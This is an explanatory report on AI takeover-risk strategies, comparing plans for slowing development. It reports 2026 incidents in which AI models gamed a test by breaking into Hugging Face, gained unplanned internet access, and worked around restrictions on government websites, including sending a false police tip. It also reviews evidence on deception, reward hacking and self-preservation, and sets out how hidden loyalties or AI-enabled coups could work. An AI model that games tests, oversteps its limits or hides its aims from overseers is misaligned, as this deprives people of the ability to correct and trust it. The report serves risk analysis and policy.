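Although Plan A is far safer, Greenblatt would put most effort into Plans C and D because work on a plan helps only if the world follows it. In 2026 he gave Plan D a 28% chance of being followed. If Plan A's chance is 10%, its 7% risk of takeover adds 0.7 percentage points to the total risk, while Plan D's 45% risk adds 12.6 points. Research that cut the risk under Plan D by a fifth would then lower the total by 2.5 points, more than research that made Plan A perfectly safe.

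The early work in Plan D may also be unusually productive, because a company that has done little about misalignment has probably not tried even easy precautions, whereas an international program with ten years would try them anyway.

People can also try to change which plan the world follows. On Greenblatt's figures, moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan C cuts takeover risk by 0.25 points, and moving it from D to A cuts the risk by 0.38 points. Making Plan C ten points more likely therefore reduces risk about as much as making Plan A 6.6 points more likely. A few executives can move a company from D to C by deciding to use its lead for safety work, while Plan A requires at least two governments that distrust each other to agree. This is why Greenblatt stresses the role of AI companies' staff and leaders.

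Someone who thinks a company could do little to improve safety in a few months will reach a different answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and another author of *AI 2040*, puts the risk of takeover at about 70% under Plan C and 90% under Plan D. *AI 2040* puts it at between 19% and 30% under Plan A. On these figures, shifting a point of probability from Plan D to Plan A reduces the risk of takeover at least three times as much as shifting it from Plan D to Plan C. On Greenblatt's figures, it reduces the risk about one and a half times as much. Much of the disagreement about where to work comes from different views of what a company could achieve in those few months.

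In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, Marsh agrees with Greenblatt that Plans C and D are the most likely and Plan A the least, but reverses Greenblatt's priorities. Marsh wants to make Plan A more likely before improving how well people carry out each plan. The proposed early steps require few resources. Congress would set up a joint committee to study what happens when AI automates AI research, agencies would hire people who understand the technology, and the government would start planning a narrow, verifiable deal with China. Most of these steps would help under any plan, so they need not divert much effort from work on Plans C and D.

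Marsh was writing for the US government and Greenblatt was thinking largely about people inside AI companies, which explains part of the difference. An engineer at OpenAI can improve a training run next week but has little influence over a treaty, and the reverse is true of a senator.

Political will also shifted in 2026. In late July, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. Endorsing a letter requires little of a company, and no binding rule has followed. Still, a strategy that assumed Plan A's chances would stay as they were in October 2025 would have missed this change. Greenblatt now says that Plan A "isn't likely to happen" but that pushing for something like it is worthwhile,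 partly because an incomplete version would still help.

### The plan to delay superintelligence until 2040

The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the forecast *AI 2027*, published its Plan A scenario on 9 July 2026. *AI 2040*, the announcement, calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, companies would build superintelligence (AI that is better than the best humans at everything, and also faster and cheaper) in 2030 without government intervention, but the United States and China intervene and delay it by ten years.

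In the story, a new American president proposes a joint system of regulation in 2029, and China accepts. Each country declares its AI chips and lets the other inspect its data centers. Companies stop training new models while engineers install equipment to verify compliance. Most of the world joins within the year. Training resumes in 2030 under rules that require AI companies to publish nearly all their research. Kokotajlo told Axios, in *First look* (2026), that companies should disclose "everything but the model weights", the numbers that make up a trained model. Outsiders could then look for dangerous practices and hidden loyalties.

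AI capability rises until 2035, when AI matches top human experts in every field. The countries then stop increasing it and set huge numbers of these systems to work on alignment, under close guard because nobody can yet be sure of their goals. The plan pauses at this level because such systems could do useful research but should still be containable. In 2040, the countries begin to advance carefully towards superintelligence.

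Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment even in a decade. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, he says a billion trustworthy AI researchers thinking at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years. The plan therefore depends on making those first systems honest enough to help, which is an unsolved part of alignment.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) argues that going slower would be safer if the agreement lasted, but that it is unlikely to last indefinitely. The precedent it gives is the American-Russian treaties on nuclear weapons, which held for decades, but the two countries fell out over Ukraine and the last treaty expired in 2026. A country could also hide a small share of its chips and, after more than a decade, train something dangerous on them. Meanwhile, better methods would let people train powerful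 AI on ever cheaper hardware, until inspectors could no longer find everyone capable of doing it.

Plan A allows the pause to continue for as long as alignment remains unsolved, but the case for its ten-year schedule is that such agreements break down. If the research took 25 years, governments would have to choose between keeping an agreement under growing strain and accepting systems they did not trust. Plan A addresses this by making progress reversible. New data centers would be built where the rival power could destroy or disable them if the deal collapsed, so that a renewed race would not start with far more computing power than the old one had.

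The nuclear comparison is also less discouraging because AI could endanger the country that builds it. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) report Kokotajlo's argument that a country's own AI systems might turn on it, whereas its own bombs are very unlikely to, so each side would have a selfish reason to go slowly even if the other cheated. Kokotajlo prefers a comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet officials coordinated constantly while the Soviets were spying on the American atomic bomb project.

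### Its chances

*AI 2040* compares its recommendation with several alternatives. Its letters for the plans mostly follow Greenblatt's, with two additions. Plan C+ relies on domestic regulation, and Plan S, for shutdown, halts frontier development for at least several years. The middle column gives estimates by Eli Lifland, one of the authors, assuming the United States attempts each plan from early 2029. The last column gives the range across five authors.

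| Plan | Chance of avoiding an AI takeover | Chance that it happens |
|---|---|---|
| A: verified international slowdown | 72% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage of China's program to gain time | 50% | 8–15% |
| C+: regulation at home slows companies by at least two months | 45% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company slows by at least a month | 40% | 10–20% |
| D: a race with at least 1% of resources spent on safety | 25% | 25–50% |

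Lifland has little confidence in the exact numbers but is confident that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. The authors think the worst path is also the most likely. According to 80,000 Hours, in July they gave Plan A "or something like it" a 5% to 20% chance. The slightly lower range in the table may reflect a stricter definition.

Their estimates of the remaining risk under Plan A also vary. Lifland's figure implies a 28% risk of takeover, four times what Greenblatt gave his own Plan A in 2025. The newer estimates cover a range of implementations, including clumsy ones, which may explain part of the gap. In July, Kokotajlo spoke of about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even under Plan A, and compared it to playing Russian roulette with everyone. Regulators would not approve an aircraft or a drug with such odds. The authors recommend the plan only because they think the alternatives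 are worse.

Critics who do not expect superintelligence soon reject the whole plan. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found the scenario so implausible that he was unsure where to begin. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said he would side with the critics if he were sure AI was a normal technology, and would be closer to supporting the plan if he were sure superintelligence was due by 2030, but he is sure of neither. The plan has real drawbacks whether or not superintelligence arrives soon, so a reader who gives superintelligence by 2040 a 5% chance could reasonably reject it.

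Other critics accept the technology but doubt the politics, and some argue that China would never sign a deal that fixed American superiority in place. The scenario includes such a deal, which gives the United States 35% of the world's computing power and robots, China 20% and everyone else 45%. The authors reply that China is already behind, so an agreement that stopped America from pulling further ahead would be in its interest. Zvi adds that peace treaties often look impossible until both sides sign them. That is a good reason to have a plan ready, but it does not make China more likely to agree.

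The scenario's economic forecast, in which the economy grows by about 50% in 2032 alone, drew some of the sharpest criticism. Hamamoto reports that James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute doubted that any realistic path led to such growth and pointed out that 50% over five years would already be extraordinary for a rich country. This objection weakens the forecast more than the policy advice. If AI changed the economy more slowly, governments would have less money to share out, but the reasons to slow AI development before superintelligence would remain.

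Richard Ngo, who helped critique drafts of the plan, complained that readers cannot easily tell which events the authors recommend and which they included for realism. Others, such as the writer Ramez Naam, think the plan's controls on computing would lead to authoritarian government despite the authors' intentions.

The authors have since changed the order of the steps. Kokotajlo told Lawfare that he may regret having almost nothing important happen before the deal with China. He now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, which would be easier and would make an agreement likelier. In August his team suggested several ways to do it:

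- a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable
- a duty to spend perhaps 70% of computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on safety work that others can inspect
- a ban on using the newest models to automate AI research, for example those less than nine months old
- a maximum level of risk, which independent assessors would enforce.

On 30 September Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee that the leading companies use about half their computing power for AI research, and that cutting the share to about 10% would slow the race considerably. These proposals are close to Plan C+. Lifland estimates that moving from Plan D to Plan C+ would raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 25% to 45%, and Congress could do it without waiting for China. The change also brings the ambitious plan closer to Greenblatt's advice, since both now begin with what American companies do.

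### If any misaligned superintelligence is fatal

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on AI risk for more than two decades, doubts that a slowdown is enough. Its researchers argue that current methods cannot reliably give an AI system the goals its developers intend, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be able to defeat every attempt to stop it, so developers would get no second try. If they are right, a company that triples its safety staff but still builds a misaligned superintelligence gets the same result as one that did nothing, at best with some delay.

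Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, apply this view to policy. They think the present course is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction. They want governments to build the means to restrict dangerous AI, up to a complete halt to frontier development, and to use them once there is enough political will. They also consider three other strategies, including a national AI project in which the United States races ahead. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* interprets their analysis as favoring a halt because that strategy depends on the fewest other things going right.

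Nate Soares of MIRI called *AI 2040* the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but he doubts that its Plan A would work as written. He expects people who work with AI systems on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people under pressure to continue would be unlikely to accept it. He still sees some value in the attempt, because it might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to shut down AI development.

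Even on the all-or-nothing view, partial measures can be valuable if they help bring about a halt. Better inspection of data centers is valuable if it makes a halt possible, and a few months' delay is valuable if governments use it to negotiate one. A safety measure that only makes companies and politicians more comfortable with continuing AI development would be useless, and possibly harmful.

*AI 2040* is sympathetic to a shutdown. One co-author, replying to a critic in a discussion of the AI Futures Project announcement, wrote that it "might even be better than Plan A". *AI 2040* still prefers Plan A, its own proposal, because it expects a shutdown agreement to collapse within about a decade. The race would then resume with less safety knowledge than under Plan A, because alignment researchers would have had only old models to study. The choice depends on how long an agreement would last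 and how hard alignment is. MIRI's case would be much stronger if governments could maintain a halt for 50 years, whereas the case for Plan A is much stronger if alignment can be solved within ten.

### A risk that falls by degrees

Holden Karnofsky's *Success without dignity* (2023) gives the fullest reply to all-or-nothing thinking. He accepts that society will probably handle AI badly, with leaky security, standards that companies can game, and reckless people at even the best developers, but he argues that this would not automatically lead to disaster.

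Karnofsky describes how a poorly prepared world could avoid an AI takeover. Systems of roughly human ability might prove fairly easy to align. Developers could then use them to look for faults in other models, improve security and do safety research. Well-behaved systems could also help contain misaligned ones if they greatly outnumbered them. A convincing demonstration of danger might persuade governments to impose strict controls. He put the chance of avoiding a takeover at more than 10% even if the field of AI safety grew no further. Greenblatt's estimate for Plan E implies a 25% chance.

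Karnofsky says that humanity is not "stuck at the bottom of the logistic success curve". A logistic curve is S-shaped, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle. If a safety improvement doubles the odds of success, it raises the chance of success from 50% to about 67% when the odds start out even, but only from 0.1% to 0.2% when they start at 1 to 999. The first gain is more than 150 times as large. Karnofsky believes that we are somewhere in the steep part, while MIRI's researchers believe that we are near the bottom, so they can agree on the shape of the curve and still disagree completely about partial measures.

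Even if alignment needs a fixed amount of time and fails completely with any less, extra time is valuable to a planner who doesn't know how much is needed. A planner who thinks six months would be enough with 20% probability, two years with 40% and ten years with 70% should expect each longer lead time to save many lives on average. Partial measures lose their value only for someone who is confident that alignment needs more time than they could gain. MIRI's researchers have reasons for such confidence, but they have not persuaded most of the forecasters who take the risk seriously. *AI 2040* reports estimates from individual authors, all of whom think the chance of takeover differs greatly between its plans.

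One of Karnofsky's reasons for hope has weakened. In 2023 developers trained their best models mainly to predict text, with only a little reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for the results it gets. He thought this was good because it gave a model less chance to learn that deceiving its supervisors gets rewarded. As he guessed, the situation has got worse, and companies now use far more reinforcement learning, on long tasks whose individual steps nobody checks. His general argument still holds, but the odds he gave for an unprepared world should be lower.

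### What partial measures did in 2026

In 2026, AI companies faced their first real test of how they respond when their systems behave in unintended ways. In the Hugging Face break-in that OpenAI disclosed in July, the model was looking for the answers to its test. Kokotajlo sees the incident as a combination of behaviors researchers had already observed separately. He expects systems with longer-term goals to fail far more ambitiously.

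On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, Axios reported. A research model then gained limited access to the internet, and from 20 September to 1 October the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the changes that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. Each model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

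Anthropic also reported, on 9 October, that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies, during tests and internal use. In most cases the model had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked it as spam, so the tip did no damage, but Anthropic took two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called unacceptable. The company suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

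Both companies also give outsiders access. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff access similar to its employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In mid-November OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These groups publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

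Outside scrutiny has already led to at least one important correction. When two researchers from METR and Redwood Research began testing how OpenAI monitored its internal AI agents, the company was monitoring none of its reinforcement learning runs. It now monitors every run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. Evaluators with this kind of access can find gaps that the company has missed or tolerated, but they cannot make it stop training, and most of the evidence is not public. The arrangement therefore falls far short of the research transparency that *AI 2040* recommends.

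The year's pauses were small on Greenblatt's scale. The industry is doing more than Plan D requires but has not reached Plan C, which starts at two months of lead time. OpenAI's two pauses lasted less than four weeks altogether, and the first covered only part of its training. Anthropic came closer when it decided to postpone its next frontier training run by at least six weeks. No government ordered any of this, and each company decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

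These events give Karnofsky's argument some support, because small failures came first, people noticed them, and companies fixed specific weaknesses. But the record contains only failures that somebody noticed. Kokotajlo warns that a misaligned system that understood its situation would hide its aims until it no longer needed to. A year of visible, clumsy and mostly harmless incidents is consistent with Karnofsky's hopes, but it is also what people would see before the kind of failure Kokotajlo describes.

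### How strong the evidence is

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies of abilities and tendencies that could lead to loss of control. For each study, three of the researchers independently judged whether the test measured what it was meant to, whether it covered the whole of that ability, and whether the result would hold outside the laboratory. They settled disagreements by majority vote.

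| Property | Judgment |
|---|---|
| Strategic deception | Weakly plausible, with the broadest evidence |
| Reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended task) | Weakly plausible |
| Agency, pursuit of wrongly learned goals, persuasion, self-preservation | Weakly plausible, from few or narrow studies |
| Autonomous replication | Speculative, because two studies conflict |
| Situational awareness (knowing what it is and when it is under test) | Weakly implausible |

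Overall they call loss of control "weakly plausible". The phrase describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability, so it neither supports nor contradicts Greenblatt's 7% or 75%. Most of the studies found worrying behavior, but the evidence is weak because the settings were artificial. In the deception studies, for example, a model might have been pursuing a goal or merely continuing a pattern that the researchers' instructions suggested.

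The selection of studies probably makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because Uuk and colleagues chose them partly for their influence, and striking results get more attention than null ones. The age of the models has the opposite effect, because the review covers only systems available up to mid-2025. It leaves out Claude Sonnet 4.5, which recognized some of its safety evaluations, and all developments in 2026. The finding on situational awareness is the most likely to be out of date and was also the most fragile, since more generous scoring would have changed its rating to "weakly plausible".

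No study in the review scored highly on whether its results would hold in the real world. The Hugging Face break-in and Claude's actions on government sites, both in 2026, partly fill that gap because they happened outside experiments. They are good evidence that models will get around restrictions to finish a task, but much weaker evidence that a model would seek power or resist correction, which is the form of loss of control that Uuk and colleagues examined and the one that could end in a takeover.

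Better experiments may not close the gap in evidence, because a realistic test of whether a dangerous system would escape and copy itself would have to give it a real chance to do so. No responsible researcher would run such a test. Regulators who demand the same standard of proof for every risk will therefore tend to neglect this one, however large it is. The review advises them to allow for this without taking resources from dangers that have firmer evidence. It recommends steady spending on realistic tests, independent evaluators and incident reporting. Tests of persuasion and self-replication would also help against people who misuse AI, so even a government that doubts AI systems will ever seek power has a reason to fund these tests.

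## Authoritarian misuse and seizures of power

Authoritarian misuse occurs when a government or small group uses AI to seize power, keep it or repress people. Making models more obedient does not prevent this, because a dictator benefits most from systems that do exactly what he wants.

### Three forms of misuse

An existing autocracy can use AI to repress its people with fewer resources. Some of the best evidence comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared local records of unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition systems. Local governments bought more of these systems after unrest, and the purchases reduced later unrest.

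An elected government can use AI to escape the courts, legislature and elections that limit it. It may weaken these checks over years or try to remove them in one night. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Within three hours, legislators got into the building and voted to end martial law. Many of the soldiers avoided using force, but armed robots that obeyed only Yoon could have kept the legislators out.

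A company, or a faction within a company, army or government, could use AI to take power it has never held. Nobody has done this yet. Amodei, who heads an AI company, concedes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that such companies are among the possible culprits.

The remedies depend on which checks on power remain. An autocracy has already disabled most of its courts and opposition, so pressure must come from abroad or from its own elite. An elected government starts with its courts and opposition in place. A company has no army, so to seize power it would have to subvert one or find allies who command one.

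### Why rulers need other people

A ruler's orders take effect only if other people carry them out. When right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch of March 1920, workers went on general strike, senior officials ignored the new government, and it fell within five days. In August 1991, the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. A leader who doubts that his troops will shoot may never give the order.

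AI could remove this check in steps:

1. AI reads messages and identifies organizers, so the ruler needs fewer informers and censors.
2. AI does the work of officials, who could otherwise delay an order or leak it.
3. AI operates weapons, so soldiers can no longer stop a crackdown by refusing to take part.
4. AI does most of the economy's work, so strikes lose their force and the government can live without taxing wages.

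Governments can already take the first step. The third requires machines reliable enough to hold a city, which no army yet has. But rulers benefit well before the last step, because once they can replace half of the police with machines, they need only the more loyal half.

Oil-rich states offer a rough precedent for the fourth step. Many political scientists think that governments with large oil revenues can ignore their citizens more easily because they depend less on taxes. Norway, the best-known exception, was a stable democracy before it found oil. If the comparison holds, countries should strengthen checks on government before AI replaces much of their workforce.

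### How an AI-enabled coup could work

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) of the research nonprofit Forethought apply this reasoning to established democracies in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They consider AI that outperforms top human experts in skills that matter for taking power, such as weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They identify three ways such AI could help a very small group, or even one person, seize power.

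The most open way to seize power with AI is to build systems that are loyal to one leader. A president or general replaces staff and soldiers with AI systems that obey only him. He can present this as modernization or as a response to a foreign rival. The coup comes once few people remain who could refuse to take part.

AI can also have hidden loyalties. Someone who controls a developer's training process could build a model that serves its customers well but helps that person seize power when the opportunity comes. Military robots might pass every security test and then take part in a coup. If a company uses AI to build its next models, the first disloyal system might pass its loyalty on to all the later ones. The plotters would not need to control the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups when other units stayed out.

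Finally, a few people could have access to capabilities that nobody else has. An executive with millions of copies of a superior model could use them all for hacking or political strategy while rivals relied on weaker systems. Developers already keep their strongest models to themselves for a time. METR found that AI research was accelerating at Anthropic, and if that continues, a lead of a few months could become much more valuable.

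These routes can combine, since an executive has the models and a head of state has the army. The rarity of coups in rich democracies is only limited reassurance, because they are rare partly because plotters need so many accomplices, and AI would reduce that need. A stronger objection is that armies buy equipment slowly and test it for years, which gives other people time to notice a plot. This objection applies most to robot soldiers and least to exclusive access, which does not require anyone else to adopt the technology. Davidson and colleagues describe plausible mechanisms, and history supports the claim that accomplices matter, but no one has observed an AI-enabled coup from which to estimate its probability.

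### Remedies and their enforcers

The usual enforcer of safety rules is the government. When the government is itself the threat, someone else has to do the job.

| Remedy | What it counters | Who could enforce it against a government |
|---|---|---|
| Published rules for model behavior | AI loyal to one leader | Employees and outside researchers who expose breaches |
| Systems that refuse unlawful orders | AI loyal to one leader | The developer, as long as the government cannot retrain or replace the system |
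| Audits for hidden loyalties | Hidden loyalties | Auditors who answer to the legislature or the courts |
| Shared access | Exclusive access to capability | Legislators, courts, rival companies and allied states that already have access |
| Legislative consent to major government deployments | Mainly AI loyal to one leader | A legislature that withholds money, and courts that support it |

Published rules let outsiders compare a model's behavior with what its developer promised. In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution for Claude that tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and specialized ones may differ. Researchers can test the public version of a model, but a classified version may follow other rules that only the government and a few contractors know.

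AI systems that refuse unlawful orders are the closest substitute for soldiers who would refuse them out of conscience. They work well against blatant crimes, such as an order to arrest the legislature. They are less effective when government lawyers have declared an order legal and no court has ruled on it. An AI system could wait for a ruling in peacetime, but an army cannot accept weapons that do so during an attack.

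An experiment at Anthropic suggests that outsiders who can only chat with a model are likely to miss a hidden loyalty. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the one team without that access failed. A company chief who had planted a hidden loyalty would therefore have a strong reason to deny outsiders such access. The goal in the experiment was also fairly harmless, and someone plotting to seize power would work harder to hide theirs.

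The choice of auditor matters as much as the method. The government's main testing body, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and so answers to the president. Congress could have its own testers, perhaps in the Government Accountability Office, which works for the legislature. If legislators and judges also had models as good as the president's, they could examine his plans with comparable skill. They would need access to these models before a crisis, because a president trying to escape oversight would not grant it later.

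Legislative consent is, in theory, the strongest remedy. A president can veto a ban on some use of AI, and Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to override the veto. But the president needs Congress to pass spending bills, so Congress can refuse to fund robots for domestic policing without a two-thirds vote. This check fails if the majority party supports the power grab, or if the government hides the deployment in a classified program.

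### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A company can also refuse to supply a government. Anthropic's February 2026 dispute with the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested how effective such a refusal is. Judge Rita Lin recounts the events in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

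American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had a top-secret clearance, and in July 2025 it won an agreement with the Defense Department worth up to $200 million. Its terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the prohibitions on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate.

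On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradict each other, since one treats the company as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to defense. The formal designation followed in early March. Congress had created the label to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting* notes that it is traditionally associated with foreign adversaries. The day after Hegseth signed the designation,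 the official who had written the case for it emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. In California, Lin provisionally blocked the measures in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Her ruling left the department free to buy AI from other companies.

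The appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it declined on 8 April to suspend the designation during a military conflict, and on 25 September it rejected Anthropic's challenge. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the two judges in the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse tasks the department considered necessary and permitted by contract. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement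 of restrictions".

The department may therefore exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may use Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The administration opposed the request on 18 November, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

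### What a company's refusal achieved

OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours of Anthropic's break with it. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in the deal were "safety theater", though he was not a neutral judge. The department had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic by 10 September, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and military users had models from OpenAI and xAI. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but only in a personal capacity. If their companies had insisted on the same two limits, the department would have had much more trouble replacing Claude.

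Even before the break, the limits were weaker than the public quarrel suggested, because they existed only in the contract. Lin found that Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model once the department had it. If officials had used Claude for mass surveillance, the company would probably not have known.

Emil Michael, the department's research chief, concluded that the department should never again depend on one supplier. Davidson and colleagues also recommend several independent suppliers for critical systems, so that no single company can control the whole army through hidden loyalties. The drawback, as the Anthropic case shows, is that having more suppliers makes it easier for a government to drop one that objects.

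The refusal still drew public attention to the two uses and led to a ruling that the government may not punish a company for criticizing it. It also did not ruin Anthropic. The company says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, but on 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in the largest stock market listing ever, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Officials kept discussing its Mythos model with the company, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using the model in April. A company without one of the world's best models would have had far less protection.

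The government has a serious case. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty an army faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. Voters choose the president and Congress, but not Amodei. A company that could veto military operations would hold the kind of unaccountable power that Davidson and colleagues fear. Freedom to change suppliers answers much of this complaint, but a democracy should not have to rely on the conscience of whichever company has the best model. If Congress had prohibited the two uses, "all lawful uses" would have excluded them for every supplier.

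The appeals court's reasoning also creates a problem for systems that refuse unlawful orders. In principle, such a system would satisfy Hegseth, who asked only for lawful uses. But if the department may exclude a supplier because its model might refuse tasks that officials consider permitted, developers have a strong incentive to remove any refusals that could lead to a dispute.

### What partial prevention means here

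A safeguard against a coup is useful even if determined plotters could overcome it, as long as it forces them to involve more people. Suppose each person they approach has a 5% chance of exposing the plot. A plot that needs 10 people then has a 60% chance of staying secret, one that needs 50 has an 8% chance, and one that needs 100 has a 0.6% chance. AI that let 10 people do the work of 100 would make secrecy about 100 times as likely.

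Governments can gain a lot of protection by keeping people in a limited number of important posts, such as those that authorize the use of weapons, approve changes to a military AI model or count votes. If each person had a 1% chance of exposing a plot, a plot with 100 people would stay secret 37% of the time. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but plotters choose loyal accomplices, and people who see their colleagues obey tend to obey too. Important posts therefore give more protection when their holders come from different parties and institutions, and when no single person can dismiss them all.

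This helps little in an established autocracy, where the ruler does not need secrecy and can replace anyone who refuses. Partial prevention there mostly means limiting how far the misuse spreads and how long it lasts. Other states can take in refugees, help people get around censorship, and refuse to sell the regime chips and surveillance systems. These measures will probably not bring a dictator down, but they can make his control less complete and help an opposition survive that could take over when he weakens.

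### Recoverable or permanent

Brundage ranks national totalitarianism below the worst outcomes, which makes sense only if such regimes eventually end or at least stay within their borders.

It is some comfort that long dictatorships have ended without foreign conquest, including Portugal's after 48 years and communist rule in Russia after 74. A modern dictator would also be vulnerable because he would depend on the engineers who maintain his AI, and perhaps on imported chips. In *The Authoritarian Data Problem* (2023), Eddie Yang and Margaret Roberts point out that censorship distorts the data that AI learns from. People who fear punishment hide their opinions, so a system trained on what they write may misjudge what they would do in a crisis. Free countries would have AI too, and might grow faster than a regime that suppressed inconvenient information.

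The historical record is a limited guide to regimes with advanced AI because people ended these earlier regimes. Army officers overthrew the Portuguese dictatorship in 1974 partly because they were tired of its colonial wars, a motive automated forces would not have. A dictator's death has often given reformers their chance, but it would matter less if AI systems kept enforcing his wishes. Even without advanced AI, a regime can last for decades. The Kim family has ruled North Korea since 1948, through a famine and two successions, and its nuclear weapons deter anyone who might remove it by force.

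Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) take this argument furthest in *AGI and Lock-In*. They argue that sufficiently advanced AI could preserve an institution's goals for millions of years by storing an exact record of them, keeping many copies of the systems that pursue them, and having the copies check one another for changes. But they assume that the institution can defeat every outside threat, which a worldwide regime might be able to do but a small country could not.

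Much of the danger comes from regimes that would last a long time but not forever. Suppose an ordinary dictatorship has a 3% chance of ending each year, and so a 60% chance of ending within 30 years. If AI cut the yearly chance to 0.5%, the 30-year chance would fall to 14%, and the regime would last 200 years on average. Most people alive at the start would probably die before it ended. The extra years would also give a powerful regime more chances to dominate its neighbors.

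Humanity could probably recover from dictatorship in a few small countries. Recovering from one in the United States or China could be harder, because either country might gain the kind of lead in AI that Amodei warns about and so escape outside pressure. Governments that practice triage should therefore treat an attempt to escape democratic checks in a leading AI power as one of the worst cases, even while its effects are still confined to that country.

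### Why much of the risk remains

In the Delphi survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts expected more than half of the catastrophic risk from power centralization to remain after pragmatic mitigations. They expected a similar share of the risk from weapons and cyberattacks to remain.

There are still good reasons to expect much of this risk to persist. The experts assigned the main responsibility for dealing with AI risks to developers and governance bodies, including governments, which are the most likely culprits for this one. Mitigations that democracies adopt do not bind existing autocracies. Many of the tools are hard to ban because they have ordinary uses, such as catching criminals or defending a border. Some safety rules can also concentrate power.

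The survey may also understate the harm of authoritarian lock-in. Its scale puts lock-in at the same level of harm as a million deaths, but Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that more than 100 million might be a closer equivalent.

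## Trade-offs between risks, and what is left undone

A measure that makes one of the three worst cases less likely can make another more likely. Most of these conflicts are over how many people control powerful AI. If only a few people do, it is harder for terrorists to get and easier for governments to supervise, but those few gain power over everyone else. Narayanan and Kapoor call the tension "inescapable", in a passage quoted by a reader in an Astral Codex Ten discussion. They expect compromise between the two aims to fail, though they think some measures, such as transparency, help with both. How severe the conflict is depends a good deal on how governments write the rules.

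### Restricting access to dangerous models

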